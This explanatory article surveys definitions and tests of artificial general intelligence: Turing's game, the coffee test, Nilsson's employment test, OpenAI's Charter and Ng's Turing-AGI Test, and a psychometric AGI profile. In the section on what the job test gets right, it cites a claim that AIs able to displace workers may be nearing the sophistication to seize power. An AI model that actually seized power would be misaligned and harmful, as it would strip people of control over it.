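# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the test of doing any job without human intervention

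## What the term AGI means and why it needs a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability. For most of the field's history, an AI system did one thing, such as playing chess or recommending films. An AGI could take on almost any task that a person can, including work its builders had not prepared it for. Several large companies, including OpenAI, have said that their goal is to build such a system, and in September 2026 some of the industry's leaders said that it had arrived. Nobody can check that claim without first settling what counts as AGI, and there is no agreement on the definition.

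### Where the term came from

The goal of AGI is older than the term. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the remark to 1965, though *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. Simon meant only what machines would be technically able to do. He added that people would keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. A machine might be able to do a job without anyone finding it worthwhile to use the machine for it. The same difference between capability and use comes up whenever someone proposes jobs as the measure of AGI.

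The twenty years passed without such machines being built. By the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and the field turned towards what people now call narrow AI, systems built for a single kind of task. Narrow AI was profitable, and Muehlhauser cites the example of R1, a program that configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Trying to build general AI became slightly disreputable. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you even talked about building real thinking machines.

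The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who feared that nanotechnology and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud already defined the term partly by the work a machine could do. He described advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud also expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence altogether, which complicates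 any test that requires a machine to match a person.

Goertzel did not know of that paper when, around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. The working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel has since been less sure whether the suggestion came from Legg or from another researcher, Peter Voss. The book came out under that title, in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2007 according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*.

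The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival label, "strong AI". In his August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it. The first is that its natural opposite is "weak AI", a needless insult to a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The second is that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" also had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

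The term AGI divided AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue had narrowed it. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made everyone else's work look frivolous. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports both accounts, as well as Bryson's point that work on narrow goals such as game-playing later helped advance the whole field.

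### Performance, generality and autonomy

Goertzel was never quite happy with the name either. "Intelligence" has no settled meaning, and Legg and Marcus Hutter, another AI theorist, collected more than seventy definitions. "General" is too strong, since any real system will handle some problems better than others. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. Gopnik told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children's fast-changing minds make them quick, flexible learners but poor long-term planners.

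This objection seems right if general intelligence is supposed to be a single quantity that a machine can have enough or too little of. It does not apply to the simpler idea that one system can do a wider range of things than another, which is all generality has to mean.

Generality in this sense is separate from performance, which is how well a system does a given task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word) were, as Musser puts it, barely articulate but general. Autonomy is a third property, the extent to which a system carries work through without a person directing, approving or correcting it. A thermostat runs for years without help but does only one task. A chatbot may answer questions on every subject well and still do nothing until somebody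 types the next one.

Definitions of AGI tend to combine a level of autonomy, a level of performance and a range of tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one judges it by its range and the other by whether it can work alone.

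In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems separately on how well they perform, whether they are narrow or general, and how autonomous they are. The performance levels ran from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, up to "superhuman". Under this scheme the ChatGPT of the day counted as "emerging AGI". But the proposal, as Scientific American notes, specified neither which tasks to use nor how many of them a system must be able to do to count as general.

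### What a test has to do

An operational definition specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether something meets it. For example, defining fever as a thermometer reading above 38 degrees is operational, while defining it as an illness that makes the body hot is not. Most early definitions of AGI are not operational. MIRI's *What is AGI?* reports that Goertzel's favourite is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". We can't use this definition to determine whether a particular machine has the ability, because it doesn't specify which goals the machine must achieve or how limited its resources must be.

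When critics complain that AGI is ill-defined, MIRI replies that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars long before they had exact definitions of either. That is a fair answer for someone trying to build AGI, but it does not help someone who has to judge a claim that AGI now exists.

An operational definition of AGI can mistakenly include a system that is not general. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs available. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, and MIRI points out that this also describes most people. It might mimic the g factor, since extra hardware would improve its scores on many abilities at once. Yet it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another, or to solve a problem for which nobody had written a component. It would still pass a test made up of tasks for which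 it has components.

The opposite mistake is to exclude a system that is general. For example, any test that requires hands will fail a program that could do every desk job. Each requirement added to exclude systems that only seem general may also exclude some that are, but removing it would let the ones that only seem general pass again.

Researchers mostly test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Using the same tasks and scoring rule lets them compare different systems or track one system over time. Many benchmarks now test agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a computer, instead of returning a single answer as a chatbot would. It consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

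Whether a model passes a test can depend on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A pass or fail therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a result reported for the model alone is incomplete.

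### Why single-task tests did not last

For decades the usual proposal was to find one task so demanding that only a general intelligence could do it. Chess was the first popular candidate. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machines that far surpass human intellect. According to an account quoted by Muehlhauser, early researchers believed that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as well as anywhere and then apply them elsewhere.

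Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could win at chess without thinking as humans do. It examined enormous numbers of positions, and it could not play draughts. Newell and colleagues had warned that there might be a trick that was to human thinking what the wheel is to the leg, very effective but quite different in its methods.

Inferring intelligence from skill at chess was reasonable, because it works fairly well for people. Human abilities tend to come together, a pattern described by the g factor, so a strong result on one hard test is some evidence of ability on others. But engineers can build a machine with one ability and not the others, so any single-task test of general intelligence relies on a correlation that may not hold for machines.

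Driving shows the same thing in the physical world. It was never an official test, but MIRI's essay says that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a car as capable as Google's driverless one as a sign that AGI had arrived. Such a car drives itself at speed among unpredictable strangers. Google's engineers achieved this partly through what the essay calls "cheats", chiefly by mapping the roads in high precision before the car drove on them. A human driver can manage in a strange town without such a map, and the 1960s researcher would have been hoping to detect this ability to cope with the unfamiliar.

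Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game is a much better test than chess, because its one task seems to contain all the others. A machine passes if it can be mistaken for a person in typed conversation, and the judge may bring up anything. Turing chose this method because it could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*). In practice, judges have a few minutes and ask the kinds of questions strangers ask. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was human while posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and second-language English excused much of its ignorance. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

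GPT-4.5 was a far broader system than Goostman, but the experiment could not show how much broader, because judges scored both on the impression they made. It also could not show whether either would be useful on a week-long task. A general system can also fail the game, since a machine that answered every question faster and better than any person would lose immediately unless it hid that ability.

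The coffee test comes from a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test in 2012, in which the robot must find the coffee machine, work out its buttons and find the coffee in the cabinet. The test requires common sense about ordinary places, which a chess program doesn't need. Robots have since made some progress towards passing it. In January 2024 the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot working a Keurig coffee machine after learning from video demonstrations, and in 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported a robotic arm that made coffee from spoken instructions and adjusted when things around it changed. Neither demonstration was the whole test, which includes entering an unfamiliar house. But they suggest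 that a robot might pass after long training on kitchens, and such a robot could still be unable to cope in an office. A system with no body would fail the test however much else it could do.

Goertzel's own proposal, also from 2012, was the robot college student. He would call a robot an AGI when it can enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. This test is harder to fake than the others, since a degree takes years, covers many subjects and requires the student to learn things it did not know when it enrolled. Its weak point is the exams. Mitchell objects to testing AI with the bar exam or the SAT, the American college entrance test, because a good mark may come from repeating training data, and a machine with a person's score cannot necessarily do what that person can. Examiners normally rely on candidates having the everyday competence that an exam leaves out,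 but they would have to check for it in a machine.

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh concludes in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. If so, a test of generality has to sample many different tasks, and somebody has to choose them without favouring whatever machines already do well. The jobs that people are paid to do are one ready-made list that nobody drew up with AI in mind, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson used it when he suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test".

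## The case for defining AGI by the jobs it can do

Nilsson made the suggestion in a 2005 article for *AI Magazine*, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. AI programs pass the employment test if they can do those jobs. Nilsson proposed to measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Because the result is a fraction rather than the pass or fail of Turing's game, researchers can compare two systems that both fall far short of human ability, such as one that can do 5% of the jobs and one that can do 10%.

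Nilsson printed twenty-two examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs. They include financial examiner, geographer, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Some take years of training and others are open to almost anyone straight away. The cleaner's job alone includes the task in the coffee test. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

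The low-paid jobs matter because the work that is hard for people is often not the work that is hard for machines. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides by Nilsson (2008), includes a chart named after the AI researcher Peter Hart in which AI grows younger as it progresses. It is a forty-year-old diagnostician around 1970 and a twenty-year-old hot-rod driver by 2005. The next point is a ten-year-old child, with question marks for the date. A test made up only of learned professions would have started with the work that computers could do earliest.

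### Why capability and not head counts

Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to do people's jobs, and later in the article clarified that we only need to be able to automate the jobs, not to have done so. MIRI reports that one of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Employment in that trade collapsed because people stopped driving buggies, so the collapse is no evidence about what machines can do.

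Counting displaced workers is an appealing way to measure what AI can do, but the count can mislead. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 essay, starts from this measure and defines human-level performance at a task as the level at which employers would stop paying people to do it. Nobody can fake that with a clever demonstration. But the essay notes that there are often no figures for how many people do a particular task, and even good figures would arrive late. Employers may be slow to change or may distrust a machine with an odd mix of strengths, and the law may reserve the task for someone with a licence. The count can also overstate a machine's ability, because software that is cheap and works around the clock may replace people before it is as good as they are.

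The law of comparative advantage also explains why people might keep jobs that machines could do. Suppose a machine drafts contracts ten times as fast as a person and cleans offices twice as fast. While machines are scarce, their owner does best to use them for contracts and pay a person to clean. The Foresight Institute essay applies this law to robots, and the law is why Simon expected people to keep some jobs that machines could do. So the fact that people still work in an occupation does not show that machines can't do it.

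### Why one system has to learn them all

Taken alone, Nilsson's fraction could reach 100% without any machine being general, if engineers built a separate machine for each job. Machines had already taken over much of one job in his sample, dishwasher, and nobody thinks a dishwashing machine is a step towards AGI.

The other half of Nilsson's proposal closed the loophole. He argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" instead of special-purpose ones. These systems could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs humans do. They would start with a modest but wide set of built-in abilities, which had to include the ability to improve through learning.

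Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted this as the working goal for AGI research because they thought human intelligence too varied for any detailed scale of measurement. They give Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of a system that falls short. Moving it into insurance or call-centre support would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task. Their first requirement is therefore that new tasks must not need reprogramming. The system may change a great deal over the years, but it must make those changes itself.

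This condition makes the employment test a test of general intelligence. It also leaves open how to build the system. Nilsson's slides list six approaches that AI researchers had tried, including imitating the brain, simulating evolution and educating a simple, childlike program. He declined to predict which would succeed.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's essay on the meaning of AGI, leaned towards Nilsson's definition and proposed testing it with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. For a lorry driver, the exam would be the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. He admitted that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he argued that many unusually able people could pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training, and that an AGI, with near-perfect memory,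 faster thinking and no need for sleep, should be able to train itself for all of them much sooner. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the test harder to pass, because the machine has to match an ordinary worker in each job and do more jobs than any person can.

A big advantage of vocational exams is that they already exist and have pass marks that licensing bodies trust. But like the exams in Goertzel's robot college test, they were designed only for human candidates, a weakness that the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in work for the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries. A driving examiner, for example, can assume that a candidate will remember the next day what she learned, so the test doesn't check for it. For this reason, most later versions of the job test drop the exam and assess the work itself.

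### The later versions

The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a higher standard of performance than Nilsson's "acceptably" but covers most work rather than all of it. It also replaces a list of jobs with "economically valuable work", which could be measured in hours, tasks or money, with different results. Business Standard splits the definition into breadth, meaning that the system can do many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning that no human has to direct every action. The Charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform or how much training it may have.

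OpenAI has not replaced this wording. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive's restatement of the company's aims, keeps AGI as the mission but does not define it. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (Tech Trenches, 2026), a critical newsletter article, defends the old definition as one that could be checked, because it "pointed at payroll".

The "drop-in remote worker" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, whose book-length essay *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) describes his AGI as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he asked readers to picture a substitute for a remote worker, not just a far smarter ChatGPT, because he expected developers to remove the limits that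 kept chatbots from using tools and carrying out long tasks.

A "drop-in" system is one that an employer could put in a person's place while leaving the rest of the firm as it was. This is a demanding condition because, as Davis notes, new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did. A system might therefore be very useful to a firm that reorganised around it and still fail as a replacement for any one employee.

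Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gives the most practical version, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

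Like Turing, Ng lets the judge ask for anything, so that the judge can probe how general the subject is. The judge also keeps the task secret beforehand, because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see. Ng drops the need to deceive the judge. In the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's game, programs did better with the judges if they simulated human typing errors, which is no use to an employer. The letter doesn't specify how many such experiences a machine has to get through, and doing one call-centre job well wouldn't show that it could do other jobs.

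The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets a much higher standard. He describes an AI that, given seed capital and told to found a company, would do so as skilfully as the most competent and experienced human chief executive who works only remotely. It could also invent new science and technology from scratch, and pilot robots from a distance with great skill after very little practice. Somebody could run millions of copies at ten cents an hour each. Although price and copying are not abilities, they are a large part of why Byrnes thinks the AI's arrival would matter more than the industrial revolution. Founding a company is also a demanding test because a founder, unlike most employees, has no job description and has to work out what needs doing.

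Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a similar-sounding test of whether an AI can make a million dollars in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make 1 million* (2023), but he meant it to detect "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he places between today's AI and AGI. This seems right, because a single commercial success could come from one narrow skill and some luck, whereas Byrnes's founder would have to succeed in whatever business the money went into.

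The roboticist Rodney Brooks also wanted to replace Turing's game with work, and his *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* describes two jobs at length. In the first, a robot looks after an old man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to lift him safely, understand him as he begins to lose words, and notice that his grandchild is no longer a baby. If he has an accident in bed and asks the robot not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep quiet. In the second, a planner with no body must design a hospital's dialysis ward on the assumption that nobody has ever designed one. The examples are strong because they include demands that a job advertisement would mostly leave out.

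The table sets out what each version asks for.

| Version | Which work | Standard | Training and help | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people do for pay, scored as a fraction | Acceptable | People teach it; no special program for each job | Included |
| Muehlhauser's vocational exams | A fixed list of economically important jobs | The pass mark for people | It trains itself beforehand | Included where the exam has a practical part |
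| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | "Highly autonomous"; training not mentioned | Not specified |
| Brooks's two jobs | Care of an old person; planning a new kind of facility | As good as one could expect of a person | Much prior knowledge, then adapts to the place and people | Included in the care job |
| Drop-in remote worker | Complex knowledge work | At or above human level | What a remote employee would get | Excluded |
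| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Any computer-based work a judge designs | As good as a skilled human | A training period and continuing feedback | Excluded |
| Byrnes's founder | Founding and running a company, among much else | The best human chief executive | Seed capital and an instruction | Only through remote-controlled robots |

### How to run the test

These versions have enough in common to combine into one procedure.

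1. Fix the system, meaning the model and its harness together, and only then draw a job at random from a list that nobody compiled with AI in mind. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, would do. From it *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a study of which occupations suit a common method of training AI, takes 894 occupations and 17,951 pairings of an occupation with a task.

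2. Turn the job into a stretch of real work. An employer supplies the setting, the tools and a project that would take a skilled person days or longer. The project should cover the tasks that matter most in that occupation, for which O\*NET's importance ratings, from 1 to 5, are a starting point. Give the same project to somebody who does the job for a living.

3. Train the system as the employer would train a new hire, with the same manuals, demonstrations and hours with a supervisor. The supervisor may explain and correct. Engineers may not write code for the job or rebuild the system to suit it.

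4. Leave the system to do the work. Customers and colleagues behave as usual, and the ordinary feedback of a workplace continues. Somebody records every occasion on which a person steps in, under rules that settle beforehand what counts as stepping in.

5. Hand the results to people who know the job, without telling them which came from the machine. They mark more than whether the work is correct. For a piece of software they would also ask whether it is efficient and easy to maintain.

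6. Draw another job and repeat with the same system. The share of jobs it passes estimates Nilsson's fraction.

Testers don't need to try all 894 occupations, because they can draw a sample at random. A system that could do only half of them would pass five draws in a row about 3% of the time, so five passes are already fair evidence that it can do most jobs on the list. Showing that it can do nearly all of them takes more draws, since a system that could do 90% would still pass thirty in a row about 4% of the time. A hundred draws would estimate the fraction it can do to within about ten percentage points. Each draw may take weeks of skilled people's time, so the test is expensive, but it costs little compared with building the system.

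The training step is the hardest to get right. New hires arrive with schooling, years of it for a paralegal or financial examiner, so it would be odd to require the machine to start with no knowledge. Brooks lets both of his machines start with a great deal of general knowledge and tests how they adapt to a particular house or hospital. Another option is to allow a fixed amount of practice. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* describes giving a system a month of practice on one set of tasks and then grading it on another. This is simple to administer but may suit some jobs much better than others.

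*Beyond the Turing Test* recommends trial projects, which some employers use in place of interviews, but concedes that it is unclear how to build a self-contained project for jobs that consist mostly of dealing with people. Ng's call-centre example suggests that the project need not be self-contained, as long as real people are on the line. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores physical tasks at zero. Anyone who wants to test the whole list of jobs has to provide a robot or state that the result covers only desk work.

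### What the job test gets right

The judges in this procedure look only at the work, so they do not have to settle whether the machine understands what it is doing or reasons as people do. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls this the pragmatic approach to general intelligence. On this view, an AI has human-level general intelligence if it has made people obsolete in most of the practical things they do, and nothing else needs to be shown. Turing's game is similarly pragmatic, but it also rewards resemblance to a human.

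The job test is also hard to pass by a trick. Chess misled researchers because they guessed at a machine's other abilities from one strong performance. The job test requires less guessing because the judge observes each ability directly and over a longer time. A trick may well exist for any one job, as Google's detailed maps did for driving, but those maps would not help much with a receptionist's work. Builders would need a new trick for every occupation that might come up. With enough money they might prepare for all 894. That is why it matters that the judge devises the particular project and keeps it secret, and why Brooks made the dialysis ward the first of its kind.

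Defining AGI by jobs also fits what people want to know when they ask whether it exists. Ng thinks the public takes the term to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work, while companies that say they will reach AGI within a few quarters usually have a much lower bar in mind. Ng has met high-school students who avoid subjects they expect AGI to make pointless, and chief executives who choose investments based on similar expectations. A student considering accounting needs to know whether a machine can do an accountant's job, and a mathematics score is only indirect evidence of that. *Beyond the Turing Test* gives people who worry about computers taking over the world another reason to watch the workplace, because AIs competent enough to displace workers are probably nearing the sophistication they would need to seize power.

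### Does it measure intelligence or economic value?

The obvious objection is that defining AGI by the jobs it can do measures a machine's economic value rather than its intelligence. A dishwashing machine is valuable but has no intelligence. Wages depend on scarcity, law and custom as well as on how much thought a job takes.

The objection has some force against the Charter's wording. If "most economically valuable work" means most of the money, a system that excelled in a few highly paid fields could go a long way toward meeting the definition without being very general. The objection applies much less to Nilsson's version, which counts jobs and ignores what they pay. He uses jobs as examples of the things people are able to do. Paid jobs are useful for this because they form a long list that AI researchers did not write, and each comes with a standard that somebody already enforces. Pay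 only determines which tasks the test includes. Passing depends on whether one system can learn many unlike kinds of work, so a dishwashing machine fails as soon as it is given a different job.

*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related complaint, that Nilsson counts only visible, paid jobs and ignores unseen and mostly unpaid digital tasks. This omission matters less for measuring ability than it might seem, because unpaid work usually has a paid counterpart. Nilsson's sample includes a home health aide, for example, and many families do the same work unpaid. But the complaint bears directly on step four. If a system gets through its week only because unseen people label its inputs or repair its mistakes, it has not done the job alone, and the record of interventions has to include those people.

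The same paper objects to the common shortcut of dividing an occupation into tasks and calling the whole occupation replaceable once software can do more than some arbitrary share of them. This shortcut probably does make automation look easier than it is, which is a good reason to test whole jobs. Tech Trenches similarly argues that the one-shot tasks in OpenAI's own test of economic work fall short of a job that someone holds for months.

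Part of the objection still holds, because some people use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and the job test measures that only partly. Step three limits the training a system receives after the draw, but not what it learned from before. Two systems could earn the same score even if one had read a few textbooks and the other had practiced ten million simulated shifts in every occupation on the list. An employer would have no reason to prefer one over the other, at least until a job came up that neither had prepared for.

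## The case for defining AGI by a profile of human mental abilities

The job test measures a machine's abilities indirectly, by the work it can do. Psychologists have tested people's minds more directly for over a century, with short tests of memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities. Some researchers would use the same kind of test to define AGI as a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, whether or not employers have a use for it.

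### The standard of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of this kind. Its thirty-three authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of it, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence that the paper uses. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of the adult's abilities and the level of each. Because the comparison is with one person, an AGI need not know everything that doctors, engineers and lawyers know between them. In this respect the definition is easier to meet than Muehlhauser's list of vocational exams, which probably no single person could pass.

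The profile is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together when many people take many tests. For example, if people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember stories well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC theory arranges such abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as working memory, and the top layer is a general ability called the g factor. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme.

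Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and gave each 10% of the total score to reward breadth. The table shows how they divided each domain and how many percentage points they gave two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Parts and their weights | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
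| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, working out what others think 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist of stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
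| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, quality of voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading, copying and reacting to a signal, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
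| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Three of the ten domains cover memory. Working memory is the information a system can keep available during a task. Storage is learning something new and still having it the next day, and retrieval is recalling stored knowledge without making up an answer.

A system earns points by reaching set scores on tests. It gets 2 points for science if it scores 5, the highest mark, on American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Doing so in only one earns 1 point. The exams are for secondary-school pupils doing university-level work, and a 5 often puts a pupil in about the top fifth of candidates. The system gets credit for common sense only if it scores more than 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and more than 80% on one about ordinary moral judgements, without using a search engine. In mathematics, the first point is for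 basic ability and the second is for proficiency, which in calculus includes problems with several variables.

The standard is therefore higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Few graduates could pass university-level exams in two sciences, solve competition algebra and also meet the marks in the other eight domains. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a degree.

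They also insist that the definition is a list of tasks, not a dataset. Anyone can check by hand, for example, whether a system can recall an address the user gave it that morning. Two testers may therefore reach somewhat different totals. Where the list names a benchmark, a good score usually counts as necessary but not sufficient, and testers should rephrase the questions in case the developer trained the model on them.

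Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by 30 points. Reasoning contributed 7 of these, mathematics and hearing 6 each, vision 4, and reading and writing together 4. Storage, retrieval and speed contributed nothing. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Their project page still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% is the score of a model from 2025, not of the much stronger ones that followed.

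### Uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues call profiles like GPT-5's "jagged". A person who got full marks in mathematics but could not form new memories would have a medical disorder, but this combination was normal for language models. The models learn from huge quantities of text, so they do best in the domains that text covers well.

Users can easily miss gaps in these models' abilities because other abilities make up for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can still work on a large program if the user pastes the whole program into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. A model with unreliable recall can look things up with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the first workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The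 second finds facts in a database but does not give the model a memory of its own experience.

Models' abilities remained uneven after GPT-5, though individual gaps can close quickly. The blogger ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 improved on many benchmarks but scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where the human baseline is 100%. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

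### Levels of performance and generality

A profile of this kind sets pass marks but does not measure how a system compares with the people around it. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks AI systems by their performance against people, and sorts them into narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

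| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
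| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent in English count when the task is English writing. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the best language models were already competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues rated them "emerging" overall because they reached only that level on most other tasks. They think "competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter fits level 4, "virtuoso", better. A later version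 of the paper renames that level "exceptional".

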